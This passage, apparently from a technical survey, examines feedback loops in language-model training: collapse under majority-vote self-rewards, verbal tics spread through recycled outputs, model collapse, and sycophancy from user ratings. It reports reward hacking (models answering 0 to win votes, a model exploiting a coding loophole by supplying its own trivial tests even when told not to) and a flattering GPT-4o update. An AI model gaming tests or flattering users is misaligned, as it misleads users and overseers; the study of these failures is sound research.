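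The two rewards can also lead to different answers. Suppose the frozen reward stays at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, but the policy starts at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, as if training on another question had nudged it. With the frozen reward, answer one still gains on answer two at a rate of 0.05, overtakes it at about time 2.7, and ends with nearly all the probability. With the live reward, answer two gets a higher reward because it is more probable, so its lead grows and answer one never catches up. Hwang and Hwang prove that with the live reward, from almost any starting point, the answer with the largest initial probability wins, however many answers there are. If answer one is correct, the small nudge has caused a permanent mistake under the live reward, but if answer two is correct, the frozen reward leads to the wrong answer.

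### Training on majority votes

Majority-vote rewards apply the same idea to problems with a definite final answer. The model answers each problem several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and a response earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The method doesn't require the true answer, but it relies on the majority being right more often than a single response.

A vote is less responsive to small changes than the reward in the three-answer example. With a very large number of samples, the leading answer would always win, so it would earn 1 and its rivals would earn 0, even if its lead were narrow. The live reward would match a frozen one as long as the same answer kept winning. The loop matters when the lead is small and the samples are few. With two answers, one with a 55% share wins a vote among 32 samples about 71% of the time, and one with a 70% share wins 99%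 of the time. The loop also matters when training on other problems lifts a new answer into the lead, because the reward then switches to that answer.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested how long such training can continue. They began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. For each update they sampled 32 responses to each of 16 problems, counted the votes, and trained on the resulting rewards. For comparison, they trained the same model with rewards based on the true answers. They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, 919 from past rounds of AIME (a US school mathematics competition), and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems taken mainly from a competition training site. They measured accuracy on competition problems outside the training sets.

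At its peak, the model trained on votes had roughly double the base model's accuracy with all three training sets. With MATH and AIME, this peak essentially matched the peak from training on true answers. With DAPO, the model trained on votes matched the one trained on true answers at first, but it peaked after around 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the other model's final accuracy. Its accuracy then fell, while training on true answers continued to bring gradual gains. One pass through DAPO takes nearly 1,090 updates at this batch size, so the decline began before the model had seen all the problems once. With MATH, a similar collapse appeared only after more than two passes.

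As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward rose suddenly and KL divergence from the base model increased sharply. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Such a policy receives the maximum reward because all 32 responses agree.

Two of their remedies still compute the reward from the model being trained. The first is early stopping. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on every held-out test set, so true answers for 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, were enough to choose a good stopping point. The second is to train on easier problems. They kept the easiest third of DAPO, judged either by the base model's accuracy or by the share of its responses that agreed with the majority. The agreement measure requires no true answers. Three passes over this subset, about as many updates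 as one pass over the full set, produced no collapse. The final accuracy was comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with true answers.

### What frozen labels show

In the most informative comparison, Shafayat and colleagues had the base model vote on every problem before training and used the winning answers as fixed labels throughout, instead of taking new votes during training. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was comparable to that reached with live votes.

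Both versions started from the same model and trained on the same problems, and neither used true answers. The stored labels contained the base model's mistakes, so if those mistakes alone had caused the collapse, the version with stored labels should have collapsed too. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the collapse depended on labels that changed with the policy.

Comparing live and frozen labels doesn't show which consequence of the changing labels did the damage. Freezing the labels removed both the feedback and a shortcut. Under live votes, a policy that answers 0 to everything gets full reward on every problem, whereas with stored labels it gets none on a problem whose label is 12. One could therefore argue that the live reward is really a fixed objective with a bad maximum, which training eventually found. The quality of the labels also differed between the versions, because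 live labels can improve and later deteriorate with the model, while stored ones stay as accurate as the base model's votes. Stability over one run also doesn't rule out fixed-proxy over-optimisation in a longer one, since a policy could still learn the systematic mistakes in its stored labels. All these experiments used one base model.

Freezing the labels may also make each update less effective. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on live votes and, after 20 updates, relabelled its current responses with the votes of the original model. The old labels were nearly as accurate as the current ones (right on 33% of problems, compared with 35%). Yet an update based on the old labels would have moved the model 63% as far in the direction set by the true answers as an update based on those answers, compared with 98% for the current labels.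 Wilson and colleagues measured this at a single point and did not train a model on the old labels. A shorter step in roughly the right direction may only slow training, which would explain why frozen labels did about as well as live ones in the much longer runs of Shafayat and colleagues.

### Sharpening and collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, attribute both the early gains and the later decline to sharpening, in which training makes the model more certain of answers it already favours. If each round reaches the optimum of the usual objective, with the KL penalty measured from the policy at the start of that round, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates stop short of the optimum but move in the same direction.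 Sharpening raises accuracy on problems where the majority answer is right and entrenches the error where it is wrong.

He et al. saw this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident answers. On 22 problems, the model only became more certain of its initial answer. On the other three, its most likely answer changed between right and wrong.

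Sharpening alone doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem. The theorem of He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes, so a live vote gives the same rewards as a stored one and sharpening needs no feedback loop. Collapse to a universal answer requires a loop because the majority answer to most problems has to change during training. This fits what Shafayat and colleagues found with stored labels, which allow sharpening but don't reward a universal answer.

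He et al. also tested whether changing the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty or number of responses per problem could prevent the decline. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates. Other rewards based on the model's own confidence failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

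In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Performance rose at first, then collapsed after 500 updates. By update 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to a question about a sugar solution and to another about the top speed of a wheel, although its working still contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k. The model could therefore still solve these problems, but it failed to carry the results from its working to its final answers. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already pointed out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could game a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

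Whether a model improves when rewarded by majority vote depends heavily on the starting model. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models with specialised mathematical training improved. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model failed at first but learned from votes after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and learned more when further pretraining on mathematics preceded the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not help. A diagnostic by He and colleagues measures how long different models can train on majority votes before failing. They trained seven models and counted the updates until fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. The counts ranged from 14 to 195, under settings chosen to make failure come quickly. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on true answers, so a short run without any true answers can help developers choose a base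 model.

### Small sets of problems

He et al. trained the same model for 600 updates on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO. Surprisingly, the model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same result each time.

A likely reason is that training on a small set stops by itself. The update depends on how a response's reward compares with the average for its problem, so once all responses to a problem agree, that problem no longer changes the model. Shafayat and colleagues suggested this explanation after training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without a collapse. For nearly every problem, the model's responses converged on a single answer, and the updates then faded. With a large set, training keeps reaching new problems on which the responses disagree, and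 giving the same answer to every problem becomes an easy way to make them agree. The KL measurements of He and colleagues fit this explanation. After 600 updates on 32 problems, the policy had moved only 0.057 nats from the base model, about half as far as with 512 problems.

The small-set result holds even when the majority votes are wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer was almost always incorrect. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers in training were right, but accuracy on two separate competition tests had still improved. Small sets therefore prevent general collapse, but they give little protection to a developer who needs correct answers to the training problems themselves.

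### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Wilson and colleagues explain how a model can learn from wrong labels. Each update adds up contributions from a whole batch of problems and changes weights that all the problems share. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but by a first-order estimate, the combined update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

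The result depends on how the contributions add up. If B vectors have a root-mean-square length s and an average pairwise alignment ρ, the squared length of their sum is

B · s² · (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

When ρ is zero, the vectors point in unrelated directions and their sum grows only as √B, but when ρ is positive, the sum eventually grows in proportion to B. For updates based on true answers, Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.022 on problems where the majority was right. In a batch of 256 problems, that makes the sum about 2.6 times as long as it would be for unrelated vectors. The errors introduced by wrong votes had a ρ of 0.0004 or less at the start of training, about the same as for a random reward, so they mostly cancel in a large batch. After a correction for sampling noise, the expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the one from true answers, within the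 margin of error, on all five models tested.

They then flipped 20% of the true labels at random, and the corrected cosine stayed at about 1, meaning that the update still pointed in nearly the same direction as the true one. Flipping 20% by a common rule, which marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, reduced the cosine to 0.29. Flipping 31% by the same rule reduced it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one. The share of wrong labels therefore matters much less than whether the errors follow a common pattern.

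This also suggests why collapse can be sudden. Answering 0 is the same mistake on every problem, so once it wins votes on many of them, its contributions add up instead of cancelling as those of more varied mistakes would. Wilson and colleagues did not test this, since their main run lasted only 26 updates. At 256 problems per update, their model had been trained on about as many problems as Shafayat and colleagues' model had when its accuracy peaked. The models and training set-ups differed, but the finding probably describes the rise in accuracy better than the fall.

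Small signs of drift already appeared during those 26 updates. The gap between the majority-vote reward and actual accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while in a parallel run trained on true answers it never rose above 0.10. The errors also accumulated slightly faster across updates than they would have if their directions had been unrelated. By update 20, the accuracy of the model's majority answers on a standard test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% when training on true answers.

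### What the theory guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* makes a theoretical case for live rewards by analysing repeated rounds of training with its log-probability reward. The results depend on κ₀, the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability that the starting model assigns to its most likely response. If p is 10% for every prompt, κ₀ is 10. In hard cases, after one round of training on n samples, the share of prompts on which the model still doesn't assign high probability to its most likely response is at least of order √(κ₀/n), apart from other factors. With further rounds, the influence of κ₀ shrinks exponentially and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n.

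The "error" in this theorem is a lack of confidence. The theorem guarantees that, on most prompts, the trained model gives nearly all its probability to its most likely response, whether or not that response is correct. In the three-answer example, a policy that ended with all its probability on a wrong answer would meet the guarantee. The theorem explains why self-rewarding can converge from a weak start, but accuracy can improve only if the starting model's most likely answers are usually correct.

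Some live rewards make better use of what the model knows. Zhang and colleagues rewarded responses whose intermediate steps consistently pointed to their own final answer, and added a bonus for exploring unlikely steps. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way reached 51.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8% after training on true answers. He and colleagues had models check their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The reward's accuracy dipped around update 200 but recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. Checking a sum is much easier than finding one, so a model can judge solutions correctly even when it often fails to find correct ones. A live reward therefore doesn't have to end in collapse, although these results cover a narrow range of tasks.

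### How much exploration prevents collapse

Developers can also add an exploration term, which keeps the policy spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong this term must be for the reward in the three-answer example. Their term pulls the policy towards equal probabilities with strength c. With n ≥ 3 possible answers, there are three regimes.

| Strength of exploration | Stable outcome | Range for 10 answers |
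|---|---|---|
| c below 1/n | One answer dominates | Below 0.10 |
| c between 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)) | Either, depending on the start | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| c above n/(4(n − 1)) | All answers equally likely | Above 0.28 |

In the middle regime, preventing one answer from dominating takes less exploration early on, when its lead is small. Suppose one answer leads with a share M below one half and the others are equally likely. Exploration stops the leader from taking over if its strength c exceeds M(1 − M) · n/(n − 1), where n is the number of answers. With 10 answers, the threshold is about 0.18 when the leader has a 20% share and rises to about 0.28 when it reaches 50%.

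These thresholds depend on the reward. For 10 answers and groups of 16 samples, they are 0.09 and 0.24 under the agreement reward but 0.36 and 0.77 under a majority vote, at least for policies with one leading answer and equally likely rivals. At a strength of 0.3, no answer could dominate under the agreement reward, but one still would under a majority vote.

GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. Hwang and Hwang found that a bonus for rare answers, if added before this division, prevents collapse when its coefficient exceeds 1/log(G − 1), where G is the group size. For 16 responses the threshold is about 0.37. If developers add the bonus after the division, the coefficient has to be two to three times as large. The 0.37 threshold makes sense if the bonus is c times the negative logarithm of an answer's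 share of the group. When 15 responses agree and one differs, the dissenting response earns c · log 16 and each of the others earns 1 + c · log(16/15), so the dissenting response earns more when c · log 15 is greater than 1.

Exploration that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority, because it doesn't change which answers are more probable than others. It can only keep the right answer among the samples. When Hwang and Hwang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on majority votes for 500 mathematics problems, the exploration bonus prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 responses was correct. However, a single response was less likely to be correct than after training without the bonus. The bonus is therefore worthwhile mainly for developers who have another way to pick the right answer from the samples.

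## Model outputs that return as training data

A reward can gain influence without changing if developers keep fine-tuning new models on the answers it selects. Each model starts out writing more like those answers, so its own samples contain more of whatever earned them a high score.

### The goblin habit

A public example comes from ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The company was not very concerned until GPT-5.4, when mentions of creatures became even more common and staff traced many of them to one setting.

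ChatGPT let users choose a personality. Choosing "Nerdy" added a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message, with standing instructions to be a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The published part of the prompt contains an instruction to use playful language but none to mention goblins, so OpenAI looked for a cause in training. Staff compared outputs with and without creature words that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. A reward unaffected by these words would have done so in about half. OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or how much higher the scores were.

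The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the answers raised the reward. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the word itself. Developers could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the same answer again. The habit could spread in either case, because training also makes a trait more common when it merely accompanies reward. In the arithmetic experiment of Soubki and colleagues, agreeing with the user became more common in this way.

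Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature words also became more common without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it samples during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning.
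5. The fine-tuned model produces the word even more readily.

When staff searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" turned out to be tics as well, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the conversation needs, so a frog in an answer about ponds doesn't count.

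The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered examples containing those words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, telling the model to limit such mentions.

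### What caused the goblins in GPT-5.5?

GPT-5.5 could have acquired the habit without any recycled data. The Nerdy reward may still have been active when the model's training began, and behaviour learned under the Nerdy prompt may have spread to other prompts within the same run. The timing allows this, but OpenAI does not say when it removed the reward relative to GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning.

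The best evidence for such transfer is the company's measurement during training that the frequency of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. One would expect that pattern if each update raised the log-probability of creature words by a similar amount whatever the prompt.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a behaviour can spread beyond its training prompt in a single run, without any outputs returning as fine-tuning data. Using a prompt about being an expert programmer, they trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on coding problems with a loophole that let a solution earn full reward by supplying its own trivial test. After training, the model exploited the loophole in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to.

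The evidence for recycled data is that GPT-5.5's fine-tuning set contained creature words, so the model had examples to imitate. It is unclear how much these examples mattered, because the company has not published how many there were, whether they were more common than in ordinary prose, or which ones a model had written.

Copying alone also has a limited effect. If 1% of the recycled answers contain a goblin and the next model imitates them perfectly, 1% of its answers will contain one too. Recycling can therefore pass a habit to a model that was never rewarded for it, but the habit will become more common only if something selects for it again. The increase from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that some selection continued, either in reinforcement learning or in the choice of answers to keep. Alternatively, the fine-tuning data may have drawn disproportionately on answers written under the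 Nerdy prompt.

Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped when the company retired the Nerdy personality, but the drop provides almost no evidence about how training spread the habit. That personality accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, so removing it would cut the total by about two-thirds even if the model's weights stayed the same.

Transfer and recycling may also reinforce each other. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins. When the training examples included the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the models mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, at a rate 62 percentage points higher than elsewhere. Across several such training prompts, goblins appeared in only 0.4% of answers under other prompts.

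Persona training spread goblins to other prompts much more when the researchers had first trained the model on goblin answers with no system prompt. The first stage alone produced goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts, and persona training raised that to 68.0%. This was an increase of about 22 points, compared with 0.4 when persona training was the only training. If the same holds for larger models and for reinforcement learning, goblins in general-purpose fine-tuning data could have made GPT-5.5 more likely to carry over whatever the Nerdy reward taught it to other prompts.

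To separate the effects of the Nerdy reward from those of creature words in the fine-tuning data, developers could train four versions of the same model: one with both, two with only one of them, and one with neither. They should replace each removed example with an answer to the same prompt that lacks the tic, so that the datasets otherwise match. They would then count mentions of goblins in answers without the Nerdy prompt, once after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning.

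| Version | If transfer is the cause | If recycled data are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward kept, creature examples replaced | Goblins increase during reinforcement learning | Goblins stay rare |
| Reward removed, creature examples kept | Goblins stay rare | Goblins are common straight after fine-tuning |
| Both kept | About as many as with the reward alone | About as many as with the examples alone |
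| Both removed | Goblins stay rare | Goblins stay rare |

If keeping both causes produced many more goblins than the sum of their separate effects, the causes would be reinforcing each other, and it would make little sense to ask what share each contributed. If goblins appeared in all four versions, that would suggest another source, such as pretraining text or a different reward.

This experiment would measure the effect of the recycled examples, but it wouldn't show that they came from a loop. To test that, developers would have to regenerate the fine-tuning data with a predecessor that had never received the Nerdy reward. If the creature words then disappeared from the data and from the outputs of the model trained on it, the rewarded predecessor's outputs must have passed on the habit.

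OpenAI's repair can't serve as a substitute, because it removed the reward and the examples together. Outsiders would also struggle to check how well it worked. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models.

### How selection compounds

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) provides most of the theory of this loop. One of its examples is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains these enlarged pictures, so a later model trained on it would learn only from the pictures users chose.

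In one mathematical model of this process, a curator sees K outputs from the current language model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is a fixed reward. The next language model trains only on the picks and imitates them perfectly. When K = 2, the curator's choice follows the same preference formula that developers use to fit reward models.

Suppose 1% of answers contain a goblin, and such answers score 1 higher than the rest. In a pair with one answer of each kind, the goblin answer wins about 73% of the time. If s is the current share of goblin answers, mixed pairs make up 2s(1 − s) of all pairs. Picking at random would choose the goblin in half of them, so the gain from selection is

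change in s = 2s(1 − s)(0.73 − 0.50) ≈ 0.46 · s(1 − s).

The share is about 1.5% after one round, 6% after five, 34% after 10, 85% after 15 and 99% after 20. The curator's taste stays the same throughout. The curve has the form of the Price equation that Soubki and colleagues derived for a single reinforcement learning run, so we can't tell from its shape whether the outputs were recycled.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises every round as long as the outputs differ in reward. The increase is at least

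((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*),

where r* is the highest reward within reach of the initial model. In the long run the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. Retraining of this kind never discovers better answers. It reweights the ones that the first model could already write, and if several kinds of answer tie for the top score, they survive in their original proportions. The proof assumes unlimited data and models that can fit any distribution exactly.

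When the curator chooses among very many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of an output by exp(r) and then rescales. After t rounds, the result is the optimal policy for the usual KL-penalised objective with β = 1/t. If one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, its relative probability therefore grows about sevenfold after 10 rounds and about 55-fold after 20. One fully optimised run with β = 0.1 would have the same effect as the first 10 rounds. Repeated retraining acts like a steadily weakening KL penalty because each new model becomes the starting point for the next.

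This case is hard to classify because the data form an amplifying closed loop but the reward is fixed. If the reward is also imperfect, the result is fixed-proxy over-optimisation spread over several generations of models.

In an experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, Ferbach and colleagues had a model generate 50,000 images in each round and retrained it on 2,500 of them, selected using a reward. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes within 10 rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class proportions still became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The goblins may have arisen in a similar way, from a trait that happened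 to score well on a reward meant for something else.

### Mixing in real data

Developers can slow this drift by adding text from outside the loop. In the goblin example, suppose a fixed part of every training set is human writing in which 1% of passages contain the tic, and the rest is selected outputs from the latest model. The share of answers with the tic then settles at a level that depends on the mixture.

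| Human text in each training set | Long-run share of answers with the tic |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 1.8% |

While the tic is rare, selection multiplies its share of the recycled data by about 1.46 each round. Dilution outweighs this growth when human text makes up more than about 32% of the mixture, which is why the outcome changes so sharply between 20% and 50%. A stronger preference for goblins would raise the threshold. Dilution also requires human text that is free of the tic. If that text comes from the web and people have been posting ChatGPT's answers there, the tic will spread into it as well.

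Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model can move from the reference data. Let K be the number of candidates the curator chooses from and λ the ratio of selected outputs to real data. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). With two candidates and twice as much real data as selected data, the limit is 0.69 nats. The condition is demanding, because real data must make up more than half of the mixture with two candidates and more than three-quarters with four, as in Midjourney.

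Within that limit, the average reward ends up higher than in the reference data. Mixing therefore gives up some of the gain from selection in return for stability. In the image experiment that rewarded confidence, a mixture with two-thirds real data kept the 10 classes in roughly equal proportions, while the reward rose and then levelled off.

### Collapse without selection

Training a model on its own outputs can degrade it even when nobody selects which outputs to reuse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, credit Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with showing that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered outputs drift away from the original data and lose variety. Researchers call this model collapse.

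Sampling error is one reason models trained on other models' outputs lose rare answers. If a model gives a particular answer once in 1,000 samples on average, and its successor trains on 1,000 samples, the answer has a 37% chance of being missing from the training set. If it is missing, a successor that imitates the set perfectly will never give that answer, and neither will any model trained on the successor's outputs.

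Sampling error is about as likely to make a habit more common as less common, and in a large dataset its effect on an established habit is tiny. In a set of 800,000 examples, like DeepSeek's for R1, chance would typically move a habit found in 1% of examples by about 0.01 percentage points per round. The mild selection in the goblin example moves it by 0.46 points in the first round alone. Chance can eliminate rare answers, but it does not explain well why a tic keeps becoming more common.

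Much of the alarm about model collapse came from experiments in which each new batch of synthetic data replaced all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse did not occur when each batch was instead added to the real data and the earlier synthetic data.

A simple example shows why. Suppose each model estimates a single average, and each new batch of data adds an independent error of the same typical size. If each batch replaces the earlier data, the errors add up, and after 100 rounds the variance is 100 times that of the first estimate. If the batches accumulate, the batch added in round t makes up 1/t of the pool, so it contributes 1/t² as much variance as the first. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the variance of the first estimate, which stays below 1.65 times that variance after any number of rounds.

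Accumulation protects less well against selection, because selection pushes in the same direction every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human-filtered data, like that used in post-training, to future work. In the goblin example, suppose the pool begins with one batch of human text and gains an equal batch of selected answers each round. After 20 rounds, about 3% of the pool contains the tic, compared with 99% when each batch replaces the last. The share keeps growing, but would take tens of thousands of rounds to reach half. Keeping the old data would therefore limit a mild preference very effectively over any realistic number of model generations.

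### Later results on collapse

Accumulation keeps errors bounded, but it doesn't make synthetic data as good as real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture ends up worse than one trained purely on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop generalisation from improving. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding, since error can stay bounded and still stop falling as the training set grows. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), long-term robustness may require adding fresh real data in every round as well as keeping the original set.

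*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examined the individual skills that Llama-3-8B-Instruct used on school mathematics problems, before and after fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data. The results suggest that such data can strengthen skills the model already has while degrading those it has barely learned. A developer who tracks only overall accuracy could miss the degradation.

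Selection can help when it adds information the model lacks. Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs. The digits became sharper when an outside verifier rejected poor images, but degenerated without the verifier.

The verifier's errors limit this improvement. In a linear regression model, Yi and colleagues prove that repeated filtering pulls the estimate towards the verifier's central estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate gets there, but not where it ends up. Early gains can therefore level off or reverse if the verifier is biased. For a language model, a checker that judges only correctness would not stop goblins from accumulating in correct answers.

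Selecting outputs by more than one standard can preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which each choice follows one of two fixed rewards at random. Suppose 60% of choices follow a reward that favours playful answers, 40% follow one that favours plain answers, and each reward scores the kind it favours 3 higher. If these are the only two kinds of answer and the mixture contains no real data, the paper's bounds put the long-run share of playful answers between 58% and 63%.

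That guarantee relies on curators seeing many candidates at once. When playful answers are already common, people who like them choose among near-equals and barely change the mixture, while people who prefer plain answers can still find one in a large selection. In the same example with only two candidates (K = 2), the smaller group's effect is subtracted from the larger group's, so the share of playful answers rises a little every round and they eventually take over completely. Many preference datasets consist of pairs, so a developer can't assume that a diverse group of raters will keep the model's outputs diverse. These results also assume that each group's taste stays the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption and lets preferences change along with the model.

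## Ratings from people whom the model influences

A curator with a fixed taste can reinforce a habit over several generations of models. When people supply the ratings, their taste may also change, perhaps partly because of the model they are talking to. The term "feedback loop" loosely covers three situations here. We can distinguish them by writing a rating as R(c, h), where c represents the whole conversation and h represents the rater's standards.

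In the simplest case, people's judgement is fallible but stable. A user who overrates flattery this month will overrate it next month, so R contains an error, but neither R nor h changes. A model can also sway people within one conversation, for instance by cheering a user up so that its later answers get better ratings. R already includes this effect because everything the model wrote is part of c, and the next user starts with the same standards. Finally, the models people use can shift their standards between rounds. Then h depends on the earlier policies π₀, …, πₜ₋₁, and the same conversation earns a different rating than before.

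The rule people use to rate responses changes only when their standards shift. However badly the model behaves, the rule stays the same when people misjudge a response or are persuaded within a conversation, unless the persuasion lasts and they return with new standards.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

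OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish the reward signals' weights, so it is unknown how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

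A fixed but badly weighted reward is enough to cause such a change, even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 1 higher on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer's total is 0.2 lower. If it has 60%, the total is 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy produces the flattering answer about a seventh as often as the candid one at the 80% weight, and nearly three times as often at 60%.

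The April model was already sycophantic at launch, so a feedback loop through users' reactions after the launch can't have caused the sycophancy. The thumbs data presumably came from people using earlier versions of ChatGPT, so the outputs of those versions helped to shape the April reward. But this would amount to amplification only if more flattering outputs had led users to reward flattery more. OpenAI does not say which versions users had rated, and neither account reports that OpenAI trained a later model on ratings of the April one.

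In the first account, OpenAI wrote that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". OpenAI probably meant that flattery pleases people at first and less later, rather than that their standards shift, because the fix it announced was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On that reading, the reward was measured too early, which can happen without a feedback loop.

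The company's checks had the same weakness as the reward. Before launch, a small group of users tried the model, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy, and the company decided to launch based on the users' response. Without a record of quality during training, we can't tell whether the model first improved and then deteriorated, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. A misweighted fixed proxy still explains everything in the two accounts.

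Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *PRISM-X* that frozen ratings can make a model more sycophantic. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that 1,500 people had given to 21 other models in 2023, so the new model's output could not affect the ratings. An automated grader scored the fine-tuned versions modestly higher on a scale from 1 to 10, by 0.50 for sycophancy and 0.63 for relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool). In 2025, 530 of the original participants tried the models without knowing which was which and preferred the fine-tuned ones. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after controlling for response length and other traits.

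"Love" reactions can have the same kind of error as thumbs ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper about Meta's chatbot, describes a reward model that predicts whether users will give an answer this reaction. The paper notes that the model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly to being refused. Its developers combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so their results also depended on the weight given to each model.

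### Training on simulated users

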